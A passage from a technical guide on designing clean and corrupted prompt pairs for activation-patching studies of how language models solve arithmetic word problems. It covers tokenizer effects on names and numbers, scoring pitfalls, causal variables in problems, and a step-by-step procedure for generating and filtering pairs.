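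Patching the last token alone can also create a hybrid. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee", and "Nancy" into "N" and "ancy". Patching the second position before the first layer turns "Emilee" into "Emiancy". In later layers, the state at that position may combine both parts of "Nancy", so the patch can transfer more of the name, but the first position still holds the state from "Emilee". Patching both positions avoids the mixture and still allows comparison with a single-token name.

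### Which names remain

The single-token rule excludes most names. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, tested 497,583 first names, mainly from Florida's voter register, on the tokenizers of 12 models. A name passed if any of its eight variants, written with or without a space and in different letter cases, was a single token. By this generous standard, 23,095 names passed in at least one tokenizer and only 4,052 in all 12.

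A name in the middle of a word problem needs the variant with a capital letter and a space before it. The next table gives the counts for that variant.

| Tokenizer | Single-token names | Share of all names tested |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse | 14,528 | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 10,108 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 6,769 | 1.4% |
| Ministral | 6,439 | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5,148 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 | 5,059 | 1.0% |
| GPT-4, OLMo 3 and Phi-4 | 5,051 | 1.0% |

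These are shares of distinct names, not of people, and the surviving names are generally the common ones. Even 5,000 names are far more than a template needs, so which names survive is a greater concern than how many.

Nayeem and Rafiei compared 7,469 fairly common names, each borne mostly by voters of one sex and one racial or ethnic group. Of the white men's names, 64.8% were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 16.7% of Hispanic women's names and 12.1% of Black women's names. Frequency and length explain only part of the gap. After adjusting for both and for gender, the odds of being a single token were still less than half as high for Black and Hispanic names as for white names. An and Rudinger had found a similar advantage for white and male names in older models.

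Requiring names to be a single token in every tokenizer narrows the selection further. Nayeem and Rafiei's rates imply that about 450 of the 7,469 names are single tokens in all 12, and that about 70% of those are white names, compared with 47% of the whole sample. Only about a dozen Black women's names remain. An experimenter who studies one model should therefore filter for that model alone. The sample is American, so we can't tell from it how often names from other parts of the world are single tokens.

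Bertolazzi and colleagues' list has the same bias. Only about two dozen of its 109 names are usually women's names, and most of the list is typical of English-speaking countries. It also includes names that are common words, such as Grant, Mark, Prince, River and Rose. These names are more likely to pass a single-token filter because their other meanings make them frequent in text. "Rose has 5 flowers" is a valid problem, but the model may process "Rose" partly as a flower.

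This matters for patching if models treat single-token and multi-token names differently. Nayeem and Rafiei compared single-token names with names of two or three tokens, matched for group, length and frequency in the records. Each prompt described an applicant or a patient and asked for one adjective. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, the single-token names made adjectives such as "competent" more likely in a hiring task. The differences were much smaller in Llama 3.1 8B and inconsistent in Ministral 3B. The researchers couldn't match the names for frequency in the training data, so the number of tokens may not be the cause. None of the tasks involved arithmetic, where the name shouldn't affect the answer.

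The bias is easy to reduce when an experiment targets only one model. An experimenter can pick names evenly across genders and groups from the thousands that pass, then repeat the experiment with two-token names. Word length doesn't matter when patching only the last position, so Cheng and colleagues could have a language model write 1,200 templates that varied freely in names, verbs, objects and sentence structure.

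## Which numbers can fill the slots?

A number has to fit its slot, as a name does, but it also determines the answer. The operands (the numbers given in the problem) have to keep the two prompts aligned, and the two answers have to begin with different tokens. How many numbers meet both requirements depends mostly on how the tokenizer splits digits.

### Digits, whole numbers and groups of three

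Older tokenizers have no special rule for numbers and store only the frequent ones as single tokens. Stolfo and colleagues used the numbers 1 to 300 with their main model, GPT-J, because its tokenizer splits some larger integers. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary, for which *Convergent Evolution* (2026) lists 819 single-token numbers from 0 to 999, so at least 518 numbers above 300 must also be single tokens. They are irregularly spaced, so an experimenter who wanted to go beyond 300 would have to look up each number.

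Newer tokenizers split numbers by fixed rules. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), early Llama models and the Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Bertolazzi and colleagues likewise note that Qwen2.5 encodes 13 as two tokens. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, show that "347 + 231 =" is four tokens in Llama 3 but eight in Gemma 2, which also splits numbers into digits.

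Models from 2026 still differ in how they split numbers into tokens. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that treats every digit separately. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes one that groups digits in threes from the right, so that each group has a fixed place value. For two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that the token count of a long number rises at the first digit and at every third digit after it. This fits groups of three from the left, although token counts alone can't prove where the boundaries are.

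| Model | Tokens for 13 | Tokens for 1234567 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 13 | Depends on the number |
| First LLaMA, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Solar Open | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Llama 3 | 13 | 123, 456, 7 |
| Trinity Large | 13 | 1, 234, 567 |

The direction in which a tokenizer groups digits makes no difference for numbers up to 999. For larger numbers, it affects which answers an experimenter can distinguish by their first token. The first tokens of 1200 and 1750 are "120" and "175" in Llama 3, but both are "1" in Trinity Large.

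*TokEval* (2026) describes tokenizers whose splitting rule allows groups of several digits but whose vocabularies contain only the ten single digits, so the rule alone doesn't determine how a number is tokenized. As with names, the experimenter has to tokenize the finished prompt to be sure.

Qwen2.5 makes the space before a number a separate token. Inside the problem this is harmless, because it adds the same extra token to both prompts. But at the end of the prompt, the model may output the space as its next token instead of the answer. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) avoided this by ending each prompt with a space, so that the next token was the number itself.

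### Operands and results together

Stolfo and colleagues required both the operands and the result to be from 1 to 300. The numbers 200 and 150 are both single tokens in GPT-J, but an addition problem can't use them together because their sum is 350.

This second condition removes about half of the possible problems. If M is the largest number allowed, there are M² ordered pairs of operands, and M(M − 1)/2 of them have a sum no larger than M. For M = 300, that leaves 44,850 of 90,000 pairs.

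Products exceed the single-token limit much sooner than sums. Cheng and colleagues filled their word problems with integers up to 50 "to avoid detokenization issues". The sum of two such numbers is at most 100, but about a quarter of the ordered pairs from 1 to 50 have a product of 1000 or more, which takes two tokens in Llama 3. An experimenter therefore has to limit the products directly.

Models that split numbers into digits can still read multi-digit operands, just as they can read a two-token name, but the operands in each slot need the same number of digits in both prompts. Stolfo and colleagues' pair of 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, which have the same result, is token-aligned in GPT-J. In Qwen2.5, 7 takes one token and 18 takes two, so everything after the second operand would shift. Cheng and colleagues' example of 5 and 3 against 11 and 7 has the same kind of mismatch in Qwen2.5, but it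 didn't affect their patching, which they confined to the last position.

### Counting the one-digit problems

Restricting all the numbers to one digit works with every tokenizer in the table. With operands from 1 to 9, there are 9 × 9 = 81 ordered pairs. If the first operand is 1, the second can be anything from 1 to 8 without the sum reaching 10. If the first is 2, the second can be 1 to 7, and so on, which gives

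8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 36

addition problems with a one-digit sum. The other 45 pairs have a two-digit sum.

Fewer number choices work for an operation pair, in which both prompts contain the same numbers and only the operation changes. For the "buys" and "eats" problem, x + y has to be at most 9 and x − y at least 1. The table lists the possible values of x for each value of the second number, y. Its last column gives the values of x for which x − y equals y, which means the answer to the subtraction already appears in the problem.

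| y | Allowed values of x | Number of pairs | x for which x − y = y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 to 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 to 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | None |

That makes 16 pairs, or 13 without the three in the last column. Leaving out the number 1 avoids phrases such as "eats 1 apples" and leaves seven pairs: 3 and 2, 5 and 2, 6 and 2, 7 and 2, 4 and 3, 5 and 3, and 5 and 4.

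Varying the names, objects and wording can turn these seven into thousands of prompts, but the prompts still contain only seven pairs of numbers. If the model handles one pair of numbers unusually, this affects a seventh of the data. Reporting the patching effect separately for each pair of numbers would show this.

Llama 3 can read and write every integer from 1 to 50 as a single token. The same count for these integers gives 1,225 pairs with a positive difference, or 1,200 after removing the 25 in which the difference equals the second number.

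### Coincidences to exclude

A result should not equal an operand. When Emma has 6 apples and eats 3, a model can get the right answer by subtracting or by copying the last number in the problem. If patching one head changes the prediction from 3 to 9, the head may have carried the information that the problem requires addition, or it may only have stopped another head from copying the 3.

Equal operands cause a different difficulty. In "Emma has 4 apples. She buys 4 apples", the answer doesn't depend on which number comes first, and the model may be particularly accurate on doubles. Subtraction with equal operands always gives 0.

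Two operations can also give the same result. For example, 2 + 2 = 2 × 2 and 4 − 2 = 4 ÷ 2, so the clean and corrupted answers would be identical and the logit difference would be zero. These cases seem rare, but they matter when few problems remain. Of the ordered pairs from 1 to 9, 21 have a one-digit result under both addition and multiplication. In 15 of these, one operand is 1, so the product equals the other operand. Excluding those 15 and the remaining pairs with equal operands (2 and 2, 3 and 3) leaves only 2 and 3 or 2 and 4, in either order. For subtraction and division, excluding pairs with equal operands or a result that equals an operand leaves only 6 and 2, and 8 and 2. Comparing these operations over a reasonable variety of numbers therefore requires a model with longer number tokens or a different way of scoring the answer.

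In number pairs, which keep the operation and change the operands, the answer to one prompt can appear as an operand in the other. For example, if the clean problem is 5 + 3 and the corrupted one is 1 + 8, the clean answer, 8, is an operand in the corrupted prompt. An attention head that copies numbers may then raise the logit of 8 even without a patch. The safest rule is to use only pairs in which neither answer is among the four operands.

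Solved examples before the question can also contain one of the pair's answers. If the examples are the same in both prompts, the extra support for that answer will often be similar in all three runs and largely cancel in the patching effect. It can still distort the model's overall accuracy, but drawing the examples' numbers from a separate list easily avoids this. In models that split numbers into digits, these checks have to apply to individual digits, because a 12 anywhere in the prompt contains the token "1".

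### When both answers begin with the same digit

Two-digit results raise a problem of their own in digit-splitting models. Take 5 + 8 = 13 as the clean problem and 3 + 9 = 12 as the corrupted one. Llama 3 has separate tokens for 13 and 12. In Qwen2.5, both answers begin with the token "1", so the usual score is

logit difference = logit("1") − logit("1") = 0

in the clean, corrupted and patched runs alike. The patching effect becomes 0/0, which is undefined. This happens with any two of the 45 one-digit pairs that have a two-digit sum, because those sums run from 10 to 18.

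Pairing a two-digit sum with a one-digit sum avoids the zero. The answers 13 and 8, for example, begin with "1" and "8". But the two problems also differ in whether the sum reaches 10, so an experiment on many such pairs may mainly find components that detect this.

Larger operands allow two-digit results with different first digits, such as 14 + 9 = 23 and 35 + 8 = 43. The score then compares "2" with "4", so it measures how the model computes the tens digit and may not show how it adds the units. Baeumel and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that respond to particular digits when Gemma 2 9B is about to write the first digit of a three-digit sum. They found many for the hundreds, some for the tens in a few layers, and none for the units. Their problems involved no carrying, so the model didn't need the units at that point. As they explain, Gemma 2 can leave the later digits to later steps,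 while Llama 3 has to produce the whole number at once.

An experimenter can instead append the shared first digit to both prompts. If each prompt ends in "1", the correct next token is "3" in one case and "2" in the other, so the logit difference between them is usable again. However, it measures only the units digit, and the prompt reveals that the answer begins with 1. The extra digit also shifts the last position, so maps of patching effects aren't directly comparable with those from the original prompts. The method fails for answers such as 23 and 43, because the added digits would differ and reveal part of each answer.

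Scoring the whole number covers both cases. The probability of a two-digit answer is the probability of its first digit multiplied by the probability of its second digit given the first. In logarithms,

log P(13) = log P("1") + log P("3" after "1")

and likewise for 12. Subtracting one from the other cancels the shared term:

log P(13) − log P(12) = log P("3" after "1") − log P("2" after "1")

The right-hand side equals the logit difference after adding "1" to the prompt, as long as the patch affects the same positions. The two methods therefore agree when the answers share a first digit. When the first digits differ, scoring the whole number adds the contributions of both digits, but it requires a separate continuation for each answer. If the answers have different lengths, the scoring must also include a token that marks the end of the number. Otherwise the score for 1 would include the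 probability that the model writes 13.

### What studies did with Qwen

The two-digit sums in Bertolazzi and colleagues' problems don't affect their main experiment, where the answers are words such as "valid". But they also searched for the components that compute the sum, using pairs such as "5 + 8 =" and "3 + 9 =". They describe the expected next tokens as "13" and "12", but in Qwen2.5 the first token of both answers is "1".

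They nevertheless report circuits for two Qwen models that reproduce 99% to 100% of the full model's logit difference on these problems. By their formula, that percentage would be undefined if they had compared the first answer tokens, so they must have scored something else, perhaps the second digit, but they don't explain what. They also report that all four models predicted the correct result every time. For Qwen, that figure would mean little if it counted only the first token, since a model that always answers "1" would be marked correct on every problem.

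Cheng and colleagues tested the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and likewise don't explain how they scored two-digit results. In one of their experiments, the possible answers are 8, 4 and 18, which differ in their first digits. Other numbers in their range can give answers that share a first digit. If the operands of two addition problems are random numbers from 1 to 50, the sums begin with the same digit about 13% of the time. The sum and difference of the same two numbers begin with the same digit in 121 of the 1,225 pairs with a positive difference, or about 10%, as in 12 + 1 = 13 and 12 − 1 = 11. If the researchers scored only the first digit, problems whose answers share that digit would have had no usable patching effect. Their results for Llama 3 don't have this problem.

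In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) limited their arithmetic experiments to Llama 3.1, where the operands and results they used are single tokens. They left out Qwen2.5 and GPT-2 in part because those models split numbers. They say most two- and three-digit numbers are not single tokens, which is correct for Qwen2.5 but conflicts with the count of 819 single-token numbers for GPT-2. They also found that Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters solved only 28.6% of problems such as "10 + 50 =". That low figure may partly reflect the scoring rather than the model's ability to add, because their target was a single token.

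### What small numbers leave untested

One-digit addition involves at most one carry, which goes into an empty tens place, so it can't show how a model handles a carry that changes another digit or causes a second carry. In 457 + 343 = 800, the units add up to 10, the carry brings the tens to 10, and a second carry raises the hundreds from 7 to 8. A model that writes digits from left to right has to account for the units before it can write the 8.

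Long chains of carrying and borrowing can be hard to learn. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes small models trained on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Early versions failed on these chains until the researchers added more examples of them to the training data.

Problems with larger numbers don't necessarily involve carrying. Baeumel and colleagues built their main problems so that no digit position carries, which let them study each position separately. Only about a third of the pairs of three-digit numbers with a three-digit sum meet this condition. In a further test, they ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the activity of neurons associated with the units digit with their activity on 347 + 415 = 762, where the units carry. The patched model mostly favoured 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, over 582, which has both. This suggests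 that other parts of the model handle the carry, which the carry-free problems could not have shown.

The benchmark *MIB* (2025) includes a search for a separate carry signal in two-digit addition. The results were at chance for Gemma 2 and only slightly above chance for Llama 3.1. The paper attributes the difference to Llama's multi-digit tokens and suggests that the models may not have such a signal.

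Yan studied a much wider range of numbers in Llama 3 8B, using prompts of the form "Calculate: a+b = " instead of word problems. The operands ran from 1 to 999, and Yan kept only sums from 200 to 999 so that every answer had three digits and fitted in one token. Sums from 100 to 199 would also meet these conditions. This restriction left 478,800 ordered pairs, compared with 81 for one-digit operands. The model answered about 99% of the problems correctly.

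The size of the set matters because a model may have memorised the answers to small problems. Sums such as 5 + 3 are common in ordinary text, so a component that restores the answer 8 could be retrieving a familiar fact instead of adding. A model is much less likely to have memorised hundreds of thousands of three-digit sums, but it could still solve 347 + 231 by combining the memorised one-digit sums 7 + 1, 4 + 3 and 3 + 2. Baeumel and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3 largely processes each digit position separately, which is compatible with this. Three-digit problems can therefore make recall of whole answers unlikely, but they don't show how the model adds the individual digits.

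## What should differ between the clean and the corrupted problem?

Patching detects only components whose states differ between the two prompts, so what an experimenter can find depends on which words they change. To choose those words, it helps to treat a word problem as a small causal model, which is a list of variables with rules for how each depends on the others.

### The variables in a word problem

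Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, used such a model to test how thirteen GPT models respond to changed word problems, without looking inside them. In their model, a problem consists of operands, operations and surface text, which is any wording that doesn't affect the arithmetic. The operands and operations determine the correct result. If a language model reasons properly, the operands affect its answer only through that result. But a language model might get 100 + 100 right partly because 100 is a familiar number.

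To separate the influence of the operands from that of the result, the researchers changed the operands in some problems so that the result changed too, and in others so that it stayed the same. When the result is fixed, any change in the model's answer must come from the operands themselves. They couldn't isolate the operation this way because a different operation needed different wording, so they compared switching to a template with a different operation against switching to one with the same operation.

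Changing only the verb reduces this difficulty, but "buys" and "eats" still differ in more than the arithmetic operation they imply. Repeating the experiment with "finds" and "loses" would show which components respond to the operation and which respond to shopping or eating.

Many word problems also need a variable for the object in the question and one for the owner. The following problem has both:

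"Emma has 6 apples and 5 pears. She buys 2 of each. How many apples does Emma have now?"

Let a be the number of apples at the start, p the number of pears and k the number bought or eaten. Then

apple total = a + k or a − k, depending on the verb

pear total = p + k or p − k, depending on the verb

answer = the total for the object in the question

The pears are a distractor, a quantity that the question doesn't need. Because of the words "of each", the pear total changes too, so a question about pears can't be answered by copying the 5. The name is missing from the equations because the problem has only one owner.

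### Seven edits of one problem

The next table lists seven corrupted problems made from this clean one. Each word, digit and punctuation mark counts as one token, so every version has 22 positions.

| Edit | Corrupted problem | Changed positions | Answer (clean: 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operand | Emma has 7 apples and 5 pears. She buys 2 of each. How many apples does Emma have now? | 3 | 9 |
| Both operands | Emma has 3 apples and 5 pears. She buys 4 of each. How many apples does Emma have now? | 3, 11 | 7 |
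| Both operands, same result | Emma has 7 apples and 5 pears. She buys 1 of each. How many apples does Emma have now? | 3, 11 | 8 |
| Order of two numbers | Emma has 5 apples and 6 pears. She buys 2 of each. How many apples does Emma have now? | 3, 6 | 7 |
| Verb | Emma has 6 apples and 5 pears. She eats 2 of each. How many apples does Emma have now? | 10 | 4 |
| Queried object | Emma has 6 apples and 5 pears. She buys 2 of each. How many pears does Emma have now? | 17 | 7 |
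| Name | Grace has 6 apples and 5 pears. She buys 2 of each. How many apples does Grace have now? | 1, 19 | 8 |

Each edit changes some variables and leaves others alone, which limits what a patching effect can mean.

| Edit | Variables that change | Variables that stay | What an effect could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operand | a, apple total, answer | k, p, operation, queried object | The component carries the 6 or something computed from it |
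| Both operands | a, k, both totals, answer | p, operation, queried object | It carries either operand or a total |
| Both operands, same result | a, k, pear total | Apple total, answer, operation, queried object | It carries the operands, not only the result |
| Order of two numbers | a, p, both totals, answer | k, operation, queried object, the set of numbers in the text | It carries which number belongs to which fruit, or the answer |
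| Verb | Operation, both totals, answer | a, k, p, queried object | It carries the operation, its result or another difference between the verbs |
| Queried object | Queried object, answer | a, k, p, operation, both totals | It carries which total to report, or the answer |
| Name | Owner | Everything else | The model's answer depends on an irrelevant name |

The answer changes in five of the seven pairs, so a late component that only writes the answer can have an effect in all five. An effect under the verb edit alone doesn't show that a component is involved in the operation. A component that matters for the verb edit but not for the number edits is more likely to be. Three of the edits change the answer from 8 to 7, so differences between their maps can't come from the choice of answer tokens.

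The order edit swaps the apples and pears because swapping the two operands of a single step would not give a usable pair. Starting with 2 and buying 6 still gives 8, and starting with 2 and eating 6 gives a negative number.

Comparison questions are another way to use order. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) pairs "Is X > Y?" with "Is Y > X?", which keeps both numbers but reverses the answer. In Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, patching had an effect at the first digit of each number and, later in the model, at the final position. The clean answer was always "Yes" and the corrupted one always "No", so it is hard to tell a component that detects a larger first number from one that just makes "Yes" more likely. Adding pairs with "<" would separate them.

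### Edits that leave the answer unchanged

Replacing Emma with Grace leaves the answer at 8, so the logit difference between the clean and corrupted answers is always zero and the patching effect is undefined. The same happens when the two answers differ but begin with the same token.

Comparing 8 with some other number, such as 7, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the logit for 8 exceeds the logit for 7 by 4.0 in the clean run and by 3.9 in the corrupted run. A patch that changes this difference by only 0.2 then has an effect of 2, twice the value for full restoration, because the formula divides by the 0.1 gap between the runs. The pair can still be a useful control if the experimenter reports the raw change in the logits. A large change would mean the model is sensitive to something irrelevant.

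The pair with the same result has the same scoring problem, but it is useful for comparison with number pairs whose results differ.

A name edit becomes measurable when the answer depends on who owns what:

"Emma has 6 apples and Grace has 5 apples. Each buys 2 more. How many apples does Emma have now?"

Asking about Grace instead changes only the last name, and the answer goes from 8 to 7. Swapping the first two names also gives 7, but it changes who owns which apples and keeps the question the same. Asking about Maria makes the problem unanswerable, which leaves no corrupted answer to use in the logit difference.

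### Several changes at once

Changing the number of apples from 6 to 3 and the verb from "buys" to "eats" turns 6 + 2 = 8 into 3 − 2 = 1. If a patch restores only the operation, the model should compute 3 + 2 = 5. If it restores only the operand, the model should compute 6 − 2 = 4. The usual score compares only 8 with 1, so a head that carries the operation perfectly could appear to do nothing.

Two changes can also cancel. Swapping the 6 and the 5 gives 7, and so does asking about pears, but doing both gives 8 again. The pair then has no usable logit difference even though two important variables have changed.

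The confusion comes partly from the scoring. If the experimenter also records the logits of 4 and 5, the pair can distinguish the operand from the operation. *MIB* scores multiple-choice questions this way. In one example, the correct option is fourth in the original question and has the letter D. In the altered question it is third, and the options are lettered E, Z, F and L, so the answer is F. When a researcher copies a state from the altered question into the original, the model should answer C (the original question's third letter) if the state carries the correct option's position, or F if it carries the letter itself.

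This works only if the researcher knows in advance which variables to look for. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend narrow changes for exploring a model and wide ones for confirming a proposed circuit. To confirm a circuit, the corrupted prompts should change every variable the circuit is supposed to handle. The researcher then corrupts everything outside the circuit and checks that the model behaves as before.

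Other studies also edit different parts of the prompt separately. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models to count letters, using prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is". They changed the word to "ada", the letter to "p", or both. Either change alone raises the correct count from 1 to 2, while making both lowers it to 0. For logic problems, Nguyen and colleagues changed the values of facts or the definitions of rules while keeping the format and length of the prompt.

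### Replacing tokens or adding noise

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts either by replacing the important tokens or by adding noise to their vectors, and compared the two methods in models of up to 6 billion parameters. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors.

One experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researchers restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was barely visible with replacement. When the researchers varied the number of layers restored at once, the peak was two to five times higher with noise, which would make a researcher much more confident that the middle layers store the fact.

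They also tested indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the correct next word is "Mary". Three attention heads called name movers copy a name into the prediction, and four S-inhibition heads keep them from copying the repeated name. They corrupted the second "John" by adding noise or by replacing it with "Mary", and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they scored patches by the probability of the correct name, they found one name mover and three S-inhibition heads with replacement, but no name movers and two S-inhibition heads with noise. When they used the logit difference, they found one name mover and three S-inhibition heads with either corruption, but the results for other heads still differed.

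Results on the same task suggest that noise disrupts the model's normal processing. In clean sentences, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the correct name on average. After replacement, they showed the same pattern with the two names exchanged, but after noise they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full clean logit difference after replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

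The results for arithmetic were the opposite of those for factual recall. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J two solved examples and then a sum, difference or product to complete, with numbers up to 250 for addition and subtraction and up to 23 for multiplication. They corrupted both operands of the last problem and patched one MLP layer at a time at the final token. For addition and subtraction, replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result. Zhang and Nanda have no explanation for this and call the sensitivity unpredictable.

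The choice of score exaggerated the peak further. An earlier study of arithmetic in GPT-J by Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan used a score that divides by the correct answer's probability in the corrupted run. This probability is usually tiny after replacement, so small differences between layers look very large.

### Which name to change

When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the repeated name, they missed at least two of the three name movers with every method and score. They then left the second "John" unchanged and corrupted the first two names, either with noise or by replacing them with unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the office, John gave a book to". They found all three name movers in five of the six combinations of method and score, and one in the sixth. They found no S-inhibition heads in any of the six.

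The roles of the heads explain the difference. Changing only the second "John" to "Mary" leaves both names in the sentence and changes which one the model should choose. S-inhibition heads carry information about that choice, so restoring one can redirect several name movers. Restoring a single name mover changes only that head's contribution to the prediction, so the effect is harder to detect.

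If the corrupted sentence uses Alice and Bob, it doesn't contain the name "Mary". Restoring an S-inhibition head can direct the name movers to the second name, but that name is now "Bob". Only a state that already contains "Mary", such as the output of a name mover, can restore the right answer.

In a word problem, changing the queried object from apples to pears should mainly reveal components that select a number, while changing 6 to 7 should mainly reveal components that carry its value. An experimenter who used only one of these edits could miss the other set of components.

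You can't tell how many variables have changed by counting the changed words. The benchmark *MIB* includes several rearrangements of the names in each sentence. Three of them work as follows for the names John and Mary.

| First two names | Last name | Repeated name | Its first position | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary (clean) | John | John | First | Mary |
| John and Mary | Mary | Mary | Second | John |
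| Mary and John | John | John | Second | Mary |
| Mary and John | Mary | Mary | First | John |

Changing only the last name alters two variables, which name is repeated and that name's position. If all three names change instead, the repeated name is different but still comes first. MIB could therefore use these sentences to test the variables separately. When it assigned whole S-inhibition heads to one variable or the other, the best match had three heads for the position and one for the name.

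### Several corrupted versions of the same sum

*MIB* also includes seven altered versions of each arithmetic problem. The next table lists the versions of "The sum of 27 and 64 is:", with two columns added for the carries.

| Intended edit | Sum | Carry from the ones | Carry from the tens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 + 64 = 91 | 1 | 0 |
| Random operands | 42 + 29 = 71 | 1 | 0 |
| Ones digit of the first operand | 24 + 64 = 88 | 0 | 0 |
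| Ones digit of the second operand | 27 + 61 = 88 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens digit of the first operand | 47 + 64 = 111 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit of the second operand | 27 + 44 = 71 | 1 | 0 |
| Carry from the ones | 21 + 60 = 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry from the tens | 77 + 64 = 141 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, both edits of a single ones digit also remove the carry, so a patching effect could come from the changed digit or the lost carry. The sum 28 + 64 = 92 would change the digit and keep the carry. The carry can't change unless a ones digit does, because the ones digits determine it. To look for a carry signal, an experimenter therefore needs some pairs that change both and some that change only the digits. A component that responds to the first kind of pair but not the second may represent the carry.

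The MIB paper gives 17 + 75 and 11 + 71 as an example of one set of pairs. Here the carry changes from 1 to 0, while the last digit of the answer stays at 2. The paper describes this set as leaving the carry unchanged, which is probably a slip, since it also says that using the other problem's carry should always change the answer in these pairs.

The MIB benchmark mainly used random operands in its search for circuits. It fixes which altered version belongs to each problem, because the altered version largely defines the task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task that kept these pairings, so differences between methods couldn't come from the choice of pairs. The choice does affect the scores. On arithmetic in Llama 3.1, one method's circuits had an average gap in faithfulness (the share of the full model's behaviour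 that a circuit reproduces) of 0.01 when the method used altered problems and 0.07 when it used average states. MIB's researchers expected this because they also evaluated the circuits on altered problems.

### Moving the symbol or the content

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) uses two kinds of corrupted multiple-choice question. One moves the correct option's letter to another option, and the other moves its content. The paper takes the state at the line break after an option and tests patching it into the corrupted prompt at both the option with the same content and the option with the same letter, separately. The table shows how much of the clean answer's logit each patch restored, where 1 is full restoration.

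| Model | What moved | Patched to the same content | Patched to the same letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Letter | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Content | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | Letter | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | Content | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The destination made little difference when the letter moved. When the content moved, Llama did much better with the same content, while Qwen did somewhat better with the same letter. An experiment that moved only letters would not have shown this difference between the models.

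The result also depends on how much of the state the patch replaces. When Wong and colleagues changed only the part of the state along a direction associated with correctness, patching to the same letter worked better in both models, regardless of which item had moved.

The order edit in a word problem involves the same choice. In the clean problem, the 6 is at position 3 and is the number of apples. In the corrupted problem, the 5 is at position 3 and is the number of apples, while the 6 is at position 6 and is the number of pears. Ordinary patching copies the state at position 3 in the clean problem to position 3 in the corrupted one, so it matches tokens by fruit. Copying the state to position 6 instead matches them by number and tests whether the state also records that the 6 belongs to the apples.

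Different edits will often produce different lists of components, but that alone doesn't prove that the model uses different mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five small models on a copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeated searches with equally common tokens. Yet connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. An experimenter should therefore repeat the search with new pairs of the same kind, and test each circuit on the other kinds of pair, before attributing a difference to the edit.

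## How is a set of pairs built and checked?

A short program can turn one template into thousands of pairs. Most of the work is rejecting the bad ones, some by inspecting the text and others by running the model.

### The procedure

These steps assume that each template comes with a formula for its answer, such as x + y for "buys" and x − y for "eats".

1. Choose the templates. For each one, list the slots, their allowed values, any conditions that link them (such as a name and its pronoun) and the formula for the answer.
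2. Set some templates aside until the search for components is over.
3. Put every allowed value into its slot, tokenize the complete prompt and drop any value with the wrong number of tokens.
4. Draw a random set of values and fill the template to get the clean prompt.
5. Change the value under study and fill the template again to get the corrupted prompt.
6. Calculate both answers from the formula. Reject the pair if the answers begin with the same token or if either equals an operand.
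7. Tokenize both prompts. Stop with an error if their lengths differ, or if any token differs outside the declared slots.
8. Run the model on both prompts and record its top prediction and the logit difference.
9. Filter the pairs by accuracy and by the gap between the two logit differences.
10. Balance the answers, then divide the pairs into a set for finding components and a set for testing them.

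In step 5, the program should edit the list of values, not the finished text. If Emma has 13 apples and buys 3, replacing every "3" in the text with "4" also turns 13 into 14. Step 7 should never fail, because step 3 has already removed the values that would cause a failure. If it does fail, the tokenizer has probably merged a value with the text next to it in a combination that step 3 didn't try.

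Balancing comes after filtering because a filter can remove problems with some answers more often than others. Datta and colleagues, for example, balanced their letter-counting prompts over the answers 1, 2 and 3, but Qwen2.5 3B answered "1" to almost all of them. Keeping only the prompts it answered correctly would leave mostly prompts with the answer 1.

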